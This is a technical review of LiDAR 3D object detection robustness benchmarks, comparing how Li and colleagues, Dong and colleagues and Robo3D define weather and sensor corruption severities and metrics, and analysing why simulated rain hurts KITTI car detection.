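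All three benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, which *Robo3D* lists among its limitations. Real rain combines drops in the air, wet roads and spray. But 25 corruptions at five levels make 125 settings, and pairing different corruptions at every combination of levels would make 7,500 (calculated for this reference). Dong and colleagues tried one combination, adding noise to the LiDAR and camera data at the same time for a detector called Focals Conv. The detector then did worse than those that use only LiDAR, although it had performed well with noise in the LiDAR data alone.

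### What "severity 3" stands for

Li et al. and Dong et al. both simulate rain with LISA, so their rain levels can be compared directly. The table also shows how much of the clear-air echo from an object at 50 m remains in the rain, calculated for this reference with the attenuation formula that the LISA paper uses as a check.

| Level | Rain, Li and colleagues | Echo kept | Rain, Dong and colleagues | Echo kept |
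|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 mm/h | 91% | 0.20 mm/h | 99% |
| 2 | 15 mm/h | 83% | 0.73 mm/h | 97% |
| 3 | 50 mm/h | 66% | 1.56 mm/h | 96% |
| 4 | 150 mm/h | 44% | 3.13 mm/h | 93% |
| 5 | 500 mm/h | 17% | 7.29 mm/h | 89% |

The two rain scales barely overlap. The heaviest rain used by Dong and colleagues falls between Li and colleagues' first and second levels. At level 3, Li and colleagues' rainfall rate is 32 times that of Dong and colleagues.

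Meteorologists commonly call rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6 mm/h and heavy above that. By this classification, Dong and colleagues' scale has three light levels and two moderate ones, although they describe it as running from light to heavy rain. The scale of Li and colleagues, who cite Wikipedia's article on rain for their rates, starts at moderate and soon exceeds the rates of ordinary rain. The world record for rain within an hour is 305 mm, which fell in 42 minutes at Holt, Missouri, in 1947. That is about 436 mm/h (calculated for this reference), still below level 5 of Li and colleagues' scale. Only short bursts of rain have been more intense.

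So "severity 3" rain is a cloudburst in one benchmark and light rain in the other. In the first, the average loss on cars stays between 25 and 27 points across severity levels from 5 to 500 mm/h. A hundredfold increase in the rain rate should change the score more than this, which suggests that something other than the rate causes most of the loss.

The snow scales differ too. Li and colleagues use 0.5, 1.5, 5, 15 and 50 mm/h, Dong and colleagues reuse their five rain rates, and *Robo3D* uses 0.5, 1 and 2.5 mm/h. Only the *Robo3D* scale stays within 2.5 mm/h, the usual limit for natural snowfall. If the rates refer to meltwater and fresh snow is a tenth as dense as water, 50 mm/h would deposit half a metre of snow on a road every hour (calculated for this reference).

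The same snowfall rate can be simulated differently even within one benchmark. Dong and colleagues simulate snow with LISA on KITTI and Waymo but with the model of Hahner and colleagues on nuScenes. A difference between the KITTI and nuScenes snow results may therefore come from the simulator as well as from the data.

Fog is the exception, because Li and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both use Hahner's fog model and set the same extinction coefficients for the first three of their five levels. These are 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m. The last two are 0.05 and 0.1 in one benchmark, and 0.03 and 0.06 in the other. All of these levels meet the meteorological definition of fog, which is visibility below 1 km.

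*Robo3D* uses the same fog model but sets its three severity levels by the backscatter coefficient, at 0.008, 0.05 and 0.2, and draws the extinction coefficient at random from a list that runs from 0 to 0.06. Hahner's formula gives a backscatter coefficient of only 0.00092 for dense fog with a visibility of 50 m. If the units are the same, even the "light" level scatters back almost nine times as much light as that dense fog (calculated for this reference). Higher levels add false points without adding attenuation, although in real fog the two increase together.

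None of the three benchmarks sets its severity levels by how often drivers meet a condition or by how much harm it does. Dong and colleagues adjusted theirs so that a person could still find the objects in the scan, except where the corruption cuts out whole areas. In the results of Li and colleagues, level 3 lowers AP by 0.3 points for rotated objects and by 46 points for snow. The level number is therefore only a rank within one corruption of one benchmark, and the physical setting behind it, where one exists, is far more informative.

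Sorting real scans by snowfall does not give a reliable severity scale either. Yang and Bos warn that broad snowfall classes can mislead, because the cars in snowier scans also tend to have more points.

### From AP to a summary score

Li and colleagues use the simplest metric. They average AP over KITTI's easy, moderate and hard objects, and define corruption error as the difference between clean and corrupted scans:

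CE = AP_clean − AP_corrupted

PV-RCNN scores 86.77 on cars in clean data and averages 42.54 over the five levels of snow. Its corruption error for snow is the difference, 44.23 points. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this difference over all corruptions and levels, and is 11.49 points for PV-RCNN.

Dong and colleagues divide the loss by the clean score:

RCE = (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean

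AP_cor is the average AP over all corruptions and severity levels. Relative corruption error (RCE) is the drop from clean AP to AP_cor, divided by clean AP. SECOND falls from 81.59 to 70.45, a loss of 11.1 points and an RCE of 13.7%. Dividing by clean AP matters most for weak detectors. PGD, which uses only a camera, falls from 8.10 to 2.42. It loses 5.7 points, about half as many as SECOND, but 70% of its score (calculated for this reference).

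The RCE of 13.61% that Dong and colleagues give for PointRCNN looks wrong. It would be the lowest of their six LiDAR detectors, but their own AP values for PointRCNN, 80.57 and 67.74, give 15.9%, the fourth lowest (calculated for this reference).

*Robo3D* follows ImageNet-C and compares each detector with a baseline, for which it uses the detector CenterPoint. With AP on a scale from 0 to 100, its corruption error for one corruption is

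CE = 100 · Σ(100 − AP) / Σ(100 − AP_baseline)

where both sums run over the three levels. In snow on KITTI, SECOND averages 54.92 and CenterPoint 48.56. SECOND falls short of a perfect score by 45.08 points and the baseline by 51.44, so SECOND's corruption error is 87.6%. Any value below 100% is better than the baseline.

The resilience rate is the share of the clean score that a detector keeps:

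RR = 100 · (average AP over the levels) / AP_clean

For SECOND in snow, this is 54.92 / 68.49, or 80.2%.

The baseline-relative error measures the distance to a perfect score, so it also counts mistakes that the detector makes on clean scans. For example, wet ground on KITTI leaves AP almost unchanged for nearly every detector tested, yet the anchor-free version of Part-A² gets a corruption error of 75.8% for it, which looks like a strong result. The same formula applied to the clean scans also gives 75.8% (calculated for this reference), because this detector was already better than the baseline, CenterPoint, on those scans.

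For the same reason, the two metrics can rank detectors' robustness differently. Over all eight corruptions, that version of Part-A² has the lowest mean corruption error, at 82.2% compared with 95.9% for SECOND, but SECOND keeps slightly more of its clean score (82.9% compared with 81.9%). Mean corruption error is more useful for finding the detector that performs best in bad conditions, while the share of the clean score kept shows how much those conditions affect a detector.

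Errors measured relative to a baseline are also comparable only within one dataset. PV-RCNN's mean error is 90.0% on KITTI and 104.9% on Waymo, but this does not necessarily mean that corruptions harm it more on Waymo, since the figure also rises when the baseline, CenterPoint, does better.

The next table shows all four summary scores for SECOND on the KITTI versions of the benchmarks.

| Metric | What it measures | SECOND |
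|---|---|---|
| Mean corruption error, Li and colleagues | AP points lost | 10.4 points |
| Relative corruption error, Dong and colleagues | share of clean AP lost | 13.7% |
| Mean corruption error, *Robo3D* | shortfall from a perfect score, relative to CenterPoint's | 95.9% |
| Mean resilience rate, *Robo3D* | share of clean AP kept | 82.9% |

The second and fourth rows both report the percentage of AP lost to corruption. SECOND loses 13.7% in one benchmark and 17.1% in the other, on different corruptions.

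Li and colleagues also sort the boxes that a detector outputs by type of mistake. A "false detection" overlaps a real object of the right class but is not accurate enough, a "false classification" overlaps an object of another class, and a "missed detection" overlaps no labelled object. The corruption risk for each type is the change in its share of all boxes between clean and corrupted scans. In snow, for example, false detections of cars rise from 9.8% to 20.0% of all boxes, a corruption risk of 10.2 percentage points.

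The term "missed detection" is misleading because it refers to a box predicted where there is no car. Recall drops by 24.9 points in rain, which means more objects were missed. Li and colleagues infer that fewer were missed, because the share of "missed detection" boxes falls from 46.0% on clean scans to 38.5% in the same rain.

### How the list shapes the mean

A mean over corruptions gives each one the same weight, so the result depends on which corruptions are included. In the car results of Li and colleagues, shear and free-form deformation contribute 27% of the total error, as much as rain, snow and fog together. The table shows how the mean over their eight detectors changes with the corruptions selected (calculated for this reference).

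| Corruptions included | Mean loss of AP on cars |
|---|---|
| All 25 | 11.0 |
| All except shear and free-form deformation | 8.7 |
| The 13 scene-level corruptions | 9.4 |
| The 12 object-level corruptions | 12.8 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 24.7 |
| All 25, with equal weight for each of the four categories | 13.9 |

Splitting one disturbance into several corruptions also changes the mean. Sensor noise is listed as uniform, Gaussian and impulse noise, once each for the scene and for objects, so it counts six times in the mean, while snow counts once.

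The choice of corruptions can reverse a detector's ranking. VoTr-SSD, a one-stage voxel-based detector, has the smallest mean loss of the eight detectors, 8.0 points, when the three weather corruptions are left out. On those three alone it loses 28.0 points, and only one detector does worse (calculated for this reference). Its published mean loss of 10.42 points is therefore a poor guide for buyers in either dry or snowy countries, who should draw opposite conclusions about it.

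How much each corruption contributes to the total error also depends on the class of object. For pedestrians, uniform and Gaussian range noise account for 34% of the total error, while rain, snow and fog together account for only 6% (calculated for this reference).

None of the three benchmarks weights each corruption by how often it occurs on the road, although this would make the mean easier to interpret. Such weighting would require data on how often crosstalk and laser failures occur, as well as rain. Some corruptions, such as sheared cars, have no obvious frequency.

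### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Several newer benchmarks extend the approach to more sensors and other tasks. *MSC-Bench* (2025) has 16 corruption types for systems that combine cameras with LiDAR. Some affect only one sensor, while others affect both. The benchmark derives the image fog from the LiDAR fog settings so that both show the same weather, whereas Dong and colleagues had graded the two on separate scales. The snow model in *MSC-Bench* still treats flakes as opaque spheres, as Hahner's did in 2022.

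Some of this work defines severity loosely. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) tests a camera-and-LiDAR detector on the MultiCorrupt benchmark, using fewer LiDAR beams, fog, motion blur and misalignment in space and time. It describes the three severity levels as mild noise, medium-strength distortion and extreme failure, descriptions that don't specify how thick the fog is.

Other researchers have adapted the format to tasks besides detection. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) builds tests for following one object from scan to scan, using real bad-weather data alongside simulated data. *ResLPR* (2025) builds similar tests for place recognition, in which a vehicle identifies its location by matching a scan with earlier ones.

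*APCoTTA* (2025) tests programs that label points in aerial LiDAR scans. Its seven corruption types leave out rain, snow and fog because drones rarely fly in them. It is sensible to choose corruption types based on the conditions in which the system will operate.

The older benchmarks also remain in use. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) takes its corrupted scans and its measure of error relative to a baseline from *Robo3D*. It adds a speed requirement, because a network that handles corrupted scans well but runs too slowly would be of little use in a moving car. The network must process each scan on a small onboard computer before the next one arrives, which allows 100 milliseconds on SemanticKITTI and 50 on nuScenes.

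Researchers sometimes use only part of an existing benchmark. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) adopts Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C but concentrates on rain, fog and strong sunlight as the weather most relevant to driving, leaving out snow, the benchmark's fourth weather corruption. SECOND loses an average of 17.3 points across all four weather corruptions and 13.3 without snow (calculated for this reference).

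## Which corruptions and which detector designs fare worst?

In 2022, Li and colleagues trained eight detectors on clean KITTI scans and tested them with 25 corruptions. On cars, the detectors lost 11.0 points of AP on average. They lost several times as much with snow and deformed car shapes, and very little with fog. The ranking of corruptions depends on the severity level and on whether the targets are cars or pedestrians.

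### Losses on cars

The table gives the loss of AP on cars, averaged over the detectors.

| Corruption | All levels | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 45.6 | 26.9 | 67.5 |
| Shear | 39.7 | 4.0 | 77.7 |
| Free-form deformation | 34.9 | 2.4 | 67.8 |
| Rain | 26.5 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| Cutout on objects | 15.5 | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Local density decrease, whole scan | 14.4 | 5.2 | 35.8 |
| Gaussian noise on objects | 12.4 | 1.5 | 29.7 |
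| Gaussian range noise, whole scan | 9.7 | 1.7 | 19.7 |
| Uniform range noise, whole scan | 7.8 | 0.5 | 18.2 |
| Cutout, whole scan | 4.1 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| Layer deletion | 3.2 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Fog | 1.9 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Random deletion of points | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| All 25 corruptions | 11.0 | 3.9 | 19.8 |

Rain and snow account for 56% of the total loss at level 1 but only 19% at level 5 (calculated for this reference). Rain causes about the same loss at every level, probably because of how KITTI stores intensities, and snow, which comes from the same simulator, causes almost the same loss as rain at level 1. Without these two, the mean loss would grow from 1.8 points at level 1 to 17.4 at level 5 (calculated for this reference), a much steeper rise than in the published means.

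Shear at level 5 cuts the average detector's AP from 85 to about 7 (calculated for this reference). No real car has such a sheared shape, so this result has little bearing on actual traffic.

The pattern of missing points matters more than their number. Deleting a fifth of the points at random lowers AP by 0.9 points, while cutting out at most a sixth of them in small holes lowers it by 7.2. Random deletion thins every surface but leaves it visible, whereas a hole of 100 neighbouring points can remove a distant car entirely. Dong and colleagues found the same contrast in 2023. SECOND's AP fell by 1.4 points when 6% to 30% of the scan was deleted at random, and by 8.0 when 4% to 20% was deleted in large groups.

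The small loss in fog is less certain. Dong and colleagues used the same fog simulator as Li and colleagues, with thinner fog at the top two severity levels, but found larger losses. SECOND lost 7.5 points on moderately difficult cars, compared with 1.6 in the earlier test by Li and colleagues, and PV-RCNN lost 4.9 compared with 1.6. Li and colleagues averaged three difficulty levels, but averaging the later results the same way barely changes the gap (calculated for this reference). The difference probably comes from how each team ran the simulator.

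### Losses on pedestrians

Li and colleagues also tested four of the eight detectors (PV-RCNN, PointRCNN, SECOND and CenterPoint) on pedestrians. Their AP averages 53.6 on clean scans and about 8 points less across the 25 corruptions. Gaussian range noise lowers the average by 37.0 points, more than two thirds of the clean score. Uniform range noise lowers it by 30.1 points, and cutting holes in the pedestrians lowers it by 20.3. Rain and snow lower it by only 2.4 and 2.6 points, which is another reason to doubt that precipitation itself causes the large losses on cars.

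A range error of 12 cm is small compared with a 4 m car, but it is a large part of the depth of a human body. Accuracy also falls steeply as the error grows. When Li and colleagues added noise only to the objects, with a standard deviation of at most 6 cm along each axis, pedestrian AP fell by 5.5 points. Dong and colleagues used noise of up to 10 cm, and SECOND lost 23.7 points when the noise affected only the objects and 26.3 when it affected the whole scan. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from noise in the pedestrian's own points rather than from noisy surroundings that the detector mistakes for people.

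The two benchmarks' fog results differ even more for pedestrians than for cars. In the first benchmark, fog lowers the pedestrian score by 6.3 points. In the second benchmark, it lowers the pedestrian score from 51.1 to 3.1 for SECOND and from 54.5 to 0.7 for PV-RCNN. A judgement that fog is harmless, based on the 2022 car results, would therefore not hold for pedestrians in the 2023 results.

### Badly placed boxes and false alarms

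Li and colleagues use "missed detections" to mean what most researchers call false alarms. Their "false detections" are mostly cars that the detector found but drew an inaccurate box around. Neither category includes cars that the detector failed to find.

On clean scans, 43.8% of the boxes for cars are correct, 9.8% are badly placed and 46.0% are false alarms. The remaining 0.4% overlap an object of another class. Averaged over all corruptions, the share of badly placed boxes rises by 3.2 percentage points and the share of false alarms by only 0.1. Shear and free-form deformation cause the largest increases in badly placed boxes, 14.6 and 11.8 percentage points, followed by snow at 10.2. Scattering extra points through the scene to simulate floating particles instead raises the share of false alarms by 7.5 percentage points and slightly lowers the share of badly placed boxes.

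Cutting holes in objects also raises the share of false alarms, from 46.0% to 51.4% of all boxes, although it adds nothing to the scan. This share goes up when correct boxes disappear. If the number of false alarms stayed the same, losing a quarter of the correct boxes would be enough to produce this increase (calculated for this reference).

False-alarm shares are also a poor way to compare detectors. On clean scans, false alarms make up 69% of SECOND's boxes and 21% of those from BtcDet, a detector that estimates the hidden parts of objects, yet the two differ by less than 4 points in AP. SECOND probably outputs many low-confidence boxes, and false alarms that rank below the correct boxes hardly lower AP.

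Recall is a better guide than AP to how many cars the detectors miss. Shear lowers recall by 23.0 points and AP by 39.7, which is consistent with a detector placing confident boxes slightly wrongly. Holes in the objects lower recall more than AP (19.4 points compared with 15.5). Many of the cars lost this way were probably ones the detector had found only with low confidence, so they had added little to AP.

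### Voxels and points

Li and colleagues conclude that voxels protect a detector from most corruptions, because summarising the points in a cell evens out small errors and gaps. Their evidence is thin, since only one of the eight detectors, PointRCNN, is purely point-based. PointRCNN loses an average of 11.6 points over 24 corruptions, as its result for local density decrease over the whole scan is missing. On the same 24, the six voxel-based detectors lose an average of 10.7 points, and one of them, BtcDet, loses more than PointRCNN (calculated for this reference).

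The individual results support part of the claim. PointRCNN has the largest loss of all eight detectors in each of the seven tests that add points or displace only a few, though often by a small margin. But when Gaussian range noise moves every point in the scan, PointRCNN's score falls by 10.0 points, less than the scores of four of the six voxel-based detectors. The two that do best in that test, VoTr-SSD and its two-stage version VoTr-TSD, lose about 5 points each. Both use a transformer, a type of network that lets each voxel draw on information from distant voxels, so their advantage may come from the transformer rather than from using voxels.

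Dong and colleagues found no clear difference in robustness between voxel-based and point-based detectors. The table shows their results on moderately difficult cars in KITTI. Losses are in points of AP except in the last column, which was calculated for this reference from their scores.

| Detector | Crosstalk | Strong sunlight | Gaussian noise | Share of clean AP lost, all corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
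| SECOND | 1.4 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.7% |
| PV-RCNN | 2.1 | 4.5 | 19.3 | 14.0% |
| Part-A² | 2.5 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 15.2% |
| PointRCNN | 9.0 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 15.9% |
| PointPillars | 7.6 | 16.1 | 3.7 | 16.5% |
| 3DSSD | 33.5 | 53.9 | 20.9 | 24.3% |

Simulated crosstalk and sunlight both move a small share of the points metres out of place. SECOND, PV-RCNN and Part-A², which all use small 3D cells (Dong and colleagues count Part-A² as voxel-based), lose very little accuracy, while the two purely point-based detectors lose much more. This pattern agrees with the earlier benchmark but isn't visible in the averages. Both point-based detectors thin out the scan by repeatedly picking points far from those already picked, which probably favours stray points. PointPillars uses cells, but each one spans the full height of the scene, so a stray point high in the air is summarised together with the car below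 it.

PointPillars does far better than the other detectors when Gaussian noise is added to every point, so small voxels don't seem to protect against this corruption. Its columns are usually about three times as wide as SECOND's voxels, which may help because a point shifted by a few centimetres more often stays in the same cell. On nuScenes, however, the same noise lowers PointPillars' score by 30% and CenterPoint's by only 23% (calculated for this reference).

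*Robo3D* reports that smaller voxels helped the detector CenterPoint on Waymo against every corruption. This may be because smaller voxels make the detector better overall, since higher accuracy on clean scans also lowers the benchmark's corruption error. The result therefore may not contradict the idea that larger voxels absorb noise.

PointPillars and 3DSSD, both designed for speed, lost the largest shares of their AP on KITTI. Dong and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between efficiency and robustness. This is still a guess, because it is based on only two fast detectors, and one of them does badly mainly because of stray points.

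### One stage and two stages

In the results of Li and colleagues, the three one-stage detectors lose 10.7 points on average and the five two-stage detectors lose 11.2. This half-point gap is too small to support a general rule. Among the two-stage detectors alone, losses range from 10.1 points for CenterPoint to 12.2 for BtcDet, the smallest and largest losses of all eight detectors.

VoTr-SSD and VoTr-TSD allow a fairer comparison of one-stage and two-stage detectors because they share most of their design. Corruption lowers the score of the one-stage VoTr-SSD by 10.4 points and that of the two-stage VoTr-TSD by 10.6. VoTr-TSD scores 5.4 points higher on clean scans and keeps nearly all of that lead on corrupted ones.

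The second stage of two-stage detectors seems to be sensitive to noise on the objects themselves. With Gaussian noise on objects, one-stage detectors lose 9.1 points and two-stage detectors lose 14.4. The one-stage version of VoTr loses 4.7 points and the two-stage version loses 7.5. Li and colleagues explain that corrupted LiDAR points lead to poor proposals in the first stage, which the second stage then relies on. The second stage also processes the LiDAR points inside each proposal in detail, and these are the ones the noise has moved. In both rain and snow, the losses of the two groups are within a point of each other.

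### Why accurate detectors lose more and still come out ahead

Li and colleagues observe that more accurate detectors tend to lose more AP under corruption. Dong and colleagues find that a detector's accuracy on clean data largely predicts its accuracy on corrupted data. These findings are compatible because a detector can lose more AP than another and still score higher on corrupted data. The table shows the drop and the remaining score for the eight detectors of 2022. Its last two columns were calculated for this reference.

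| Detector | Clean AP | Mean loss | AP remaining | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BtcDet | 87.3 | 12.2 | 75.1 | 14.0% |
| PV-RCNN | 86.8 | 11.5 | 75.3 | 13.2% |
| SE-SSD | 86.4 | 11.2 | 75.3 | 12.9% |
| VoTr-TSD | 86.4 | 10.6 | 75.8 | 12.3% |
| SECOND | 83.7 | 10.4 | 73.3 | 12.4% |
| PointRCNN | 82.8 | 11.6 | 71.2 | 14.1% |
| CenterPoint | 82.1 | 10.1 | 72.1 | 12.3% |
| VoTr-SSD | 81.0 | 10.4 | 70.6 | 12.9% |

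The four most accurate detectors on clean scans are also the four most accurate on corrupted ones, but their order is almost reversed, with BtcDet falling from first to fourth. In a straight-line fit across all eight detectors (calculated for this reference), each additional point of clean AP goes with 0.19 points of additional loss, so a detector keeps about four fifths of its lead on corrupted scans.

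More accurate detectors have only a weak tendency to lose more under corruption. In Dong and colleagues' tests on KITTI, PV-RCNN has the highest clean score of the six LiDAR-only detectors and loses 11.8 points, while PointPillars has the lowest and loses 12.9. In *Robo3D*, more accurate detectors on nuScenes generally had smaller corruption errors but kept a smaller share of their clean score.

Clean accuracy is a weaker predictor of robustness across datasets. Relative to the CenterPoint baseline, SECOND's corruption error is 95.9% on KITTI and 97.5% on nuScenes, but 121.4% on Waymo. Only PointPillars ranks the same on all three, with the largest error. The sensor may be part of the reason. Kong and colleagues found that detectors trained on the 64-beam scans of KITTI and Waymo were less robust to motion blur and snow than those trained on the sparser scans of nuScenes. They suspect that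 training on sparse data makes a detector more tolerant of local noise.

### Adding a camera

Fusion detectors combine LiDAR with camera images, which show colour and texture but not distance. Dong and colleagues tested three of them (FUTR3D, TransFusion and BEVFusion) on nuScenes. The table compares them with CenterPoint, the best LiDAR-only detector in that test. Scores are mean AP (mAP) over ten object classes. The published averages for fusion detectors include corruptions that leave the LiDAR data intact, so the average loss was recalculated for this report using only the 21 corruptions that apply to all four detectors.

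| Detector | Clean mAP | Average share lost | mAP with Gaussian camera noise | mAP with faulty motion compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 59.3 | 16.0% | not applicable | 11.0 |
| FUTR3D | 64.2 | 11.8% | 55.0 | 31.9 |
| TransFusion | 66.4 | 12.7% | 64.5 | 9.0 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 11.6% | 64.4 | 27.6 |

The fusion detectors are more accurate on clean data and lose a smaller share of that accuracy under corruption, but they differ in how much they rely on each sensor. FUTR3D loses the most accuracy from noisy images and the least from faulty motion compensation, while the opposite is true of TransFusion. Testing only LiDAR faults would therefore rank them differently than testing only camera faults.

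Faulty motion compensation is the most harmful corruption on average across these four detectors (calculated for this reference), although FUTR3D and BEVFusion lose even more from a reduced LiDAR field of view. Dong and colleagues call motion-level corruptions the most harmful type. The chosen settings explain much of this ranking, since even the mildest rotation noise can shift a point 40 m away by most of a metre. With a smaller error, this corruption might have been among the least harmful.

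Camera images help fusion detectors surprisingly little when the LiDAR loses part of its field of view. On average over the five levels, the simulated LiDAR covers 42% of the full circle, and the fusion detectors keep 37% to 41% of their clean mAP (calculated for this reference). The cameras still cover the full circle, so these detectors apparently find almost nothing where there are no LiDAR points.

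On KITTI, fusion detectors can do worse than LiDAR-only ones when the corruption affects both sensors. Simulated fog lowers the fusion detector Focals Conv from 85.9 to 44.6 AP, while PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, still scores 79.5. Clean images can help when the LiDAR data is corrupted, but only if the network can rely on them. With Gaussian noise only in the LiDAR data, Focals Conv loses just 3.7 AP, while EPNet, the other fusion detector in the test, loses 21.8, more than any LiDAR-only detector.

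Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, explain how one bad sensor can spoil the output of a detector that combines LiDAR and camera data. Many of these detectors convert both inputs into maps of features seen from above and merge the maps early, after which the network can't easily separate damaged information from intact information. Ding and colleagues instead split each map into features that both sensors can supply, such as an object's position and size, and features that only one can. Three branches then handle LiDAR faults, camera faults and faults in both, and the network gives more weight to whichever branch seems most reliable. Their detector, trained only on clean nuScenes data, did better than recent alternatives on every type of corruption they tested.

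### Newer detectors

Little recent evidence exists on how weather and sensor noise affect newer LiDAR-only detectors. The experiments in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) still use PointRCNN and SECOND, which were in the 2022 and 2023 benchmarks. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) found two newer LiDAR-only detectors as vulnerable as their predecessors to deliberate attacks on the point cloud, but such attacks are a different test from weather and sensor noise. It is therefore still unclear whether the older rankings hold for newer LiDAR-only designs.

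More results exist for fusion detectors. On the nuScenes benchmark of Dong and colleagues, the lighter version of the detector in *DepthFusion* (2025) averages 63.1 mAP under corruption, 6.7 points below its clean score. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) averages 68.5, down from 74.9. These two detectors, BEVFusion and TransFusion rank in the same order on clean and corrupted scans, and the more accurate ones also lose a smaller share of their score. MambaFusion loses 8.6% and DepthFusion 9.6%, while the two older detectors lose 10.8% and 11.5% (based on published averages, partly calculated for this reference). The comparison is approximate because MambaFusion's average covers 20 corruption types. MambaFusion is still weak in snow, where it scores 1.9 points below RoboFusion, an earlier fusion detector.

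Detectors rank differently under a different set of corruptions. *MSC-Bench* tested six fusion detectors in January 2025, using the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as size and heading. BEVFusion, the most robust fusion detector in the 2023 test, kept only 54.9% of its clean score, the lowest share of the six. TransFusion kept 60.1%. IS-Fusion had the highest clean score, 74.0, but kept 62.1% of it, while CMT scored 72.9 on clean data and kept 67.2%. On corrupted data, CMT therefore scored about 3 points higher than IS-Fusion and 10 points higher than BEVFusion (calculated for this reference).

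The choice of corruptions probably explains much of BEVFusion's fall. Six of the 16 types in *MSC-Bench* combine a camera fault with a LiDAR fault, and another removes up to 20 of the LiDAR's 32 beams. Dong and colleagues did not remove whole beams or include combined faults in their averages. The combined faults were particularly harmful. Losing camera views or LiDAR points on vehicles had little effect alone, but losing both reduced the scores substantially. Image size may also matter, since CMT received images more than five times as large as BEVFusion's (calculated for this reference).

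## Why does simulated rain cost far more accuracy on KITTI than on nuScenes?

The most likely cause is the intensity value that KITTI stores with each point. LISA uses this value as the surface's reflectivity, and it is usually zero for points on KITTI's cars. As published, LISA would remove every zero-intensity point from its car, even in the lightest rain.

Two results suggest a problem of this kind. Li and colleagues found in 2022 that detectors lose 27.1 points of AP on cars whether the rain falls at 5 mm/h or 500 mm/h. In 2023, Dong and colleagues tested PointPillars on KITTI and nuScenes with the same simulator and rain rates. Its AP on KITTI's easy cars fell from 87.75 to 55.17, but its overall nuScenes detection score (NDS) fell only from 46.86 to 46.79.

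### The rain rate hardly matters on KITTI

Three teams have tested PV-RCNN on KITTI scans with rain simulated by LISA, using very different rainfall rates. The table shows how much accuracy PV-RCNN lost on cars, averaged over KITTI's three difficulty levels (partly calculated for this reference).

| Test | Average rain rate | Loss of AP |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 2023 | 2.6 mm/h | 28.9 |
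| Kilic and colleagues, 2021 | 20 mm/h | 21.2 |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | 144 mm/h | 25.1 |

The lightest rain causes the largest loss in accuracy. Each team used its own copy of the detector, so differences of a few points mean little, but a 56-fold difference in rain rate should have a visible effect.

The type of precipitation also makes little difference in Dong and colleagues' test. They simulated KITTI's snow with LISA too, at the same rates as the rain, and each of the six LiDAR-only detectors scores within 1.1 points of its rain result on moderately difficult cars. SECOND, for example, scores 52.55 in rain and 52.34 in snow.

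Li and colleagues' lightest snow also lowers accuracy about as much as their rain does, but the loss reaches 45.8 points at 5 mm/h. Apparently, applying LISA at all lowers accuracy on KITTI by about 26 points, and heavier snow lowers it further. It is unclear why Dong and colleagues' snow, which reaches 7.29 mm/h, lowers accuracy no more than their rain does. Both papers give only the snowfall rates, so the two teams may have used different values for other snow settings.

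### Points with an intensity of zero

Li and colleagues found that points with a stored intensity of zero make up 58.94% of the points on cars but only 10.01% of those on pedestrians. Pedestrian AP falls by just 2.4 points in rain. They give two explanations for the link between zero-intensity points and lost accuracy. In the main text, they say that these points cause a fixed loss because the rain level does not affect them, while in the appendix they say that dense drops easily block them.

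The algorithm that Kilic and colleagues published suggests a simpler mechanism that doesn't require raindrops. LISA scales an object's echo with the stored intensity, so a point with zero intensity has zero echo at any distance and in any rain. Because that echo can't reach the detection limit, LISA removes the point from the car, either by deleting it or by moving it to a raindrop that returns a detectable echo.

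The real sensor reported these points, so some light must have come back. A stored zero probably means that the value was too small to record after the sensor's corrections.

Points with low intensities have the same problem, as in the 60 m example in the section on rain. In dry air, LISA keeps a point with stored intensity ρ at distance R only if

ρ ≥ 0.9 · (R / R_max)²

The table shows the lowest stored intensity that passes this limit at KITTI's maximum range of 120 m. For the rainy columns, the right-hand side is multiplied by exp(2αR), where α comes from the formula that Kilic and colleagues use as a check (calculated for this reference).

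| Distance | Dry air | 5 mm/h | 50 mm/h | 500 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 20 m | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| 30 m | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.164 |
| 50 m | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.235 | 0.928 |

The limit is almost the same in dry air as in light rain of 5 mm/h, so LISA would delete most of the points it deletes in that rain even if the air were dry.

This explanation for the loss of AP is an inference from the printed algorithm. Li and colleagues report no run of LISA without rain, so their results can't show how much of the 27-point loss would occur even without rain.

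Other results support the inference. Dong and colleagues tested four LiDAR-only detectors on KITTI's three object classes. The table gives the detectors' average loss of accuracy in simulated rain at KITTI's moderate difficulty level (calculated for this reference).

| Class | Loss of AP |
|---|---|
| Cars | 33.3 |
| Cyclists | 15.0 |
| Pedestrians | 0.2 |

Two of the detectors, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, even score slightly higher on pedestrians in rain than on clean scans. Real raindrops and attenuation would affect all three classes, and a pedestrian has fewer points to lose than a car at the same distance. KITTI requires a closer overlap for cars (0.7) than for the other two classes (0.5), which may explain part of the difference. But simulated fog reduces pedestrian AP to nearly zero in the same benchmark, so the looser requirement doesn't generally keep pedestrian scores high. If stored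 intensity is the cause, the share of points with zero intensity on cyclists should lie between the shares on pedestrians and cars, but Li and colleagues give no figure for cyclists.

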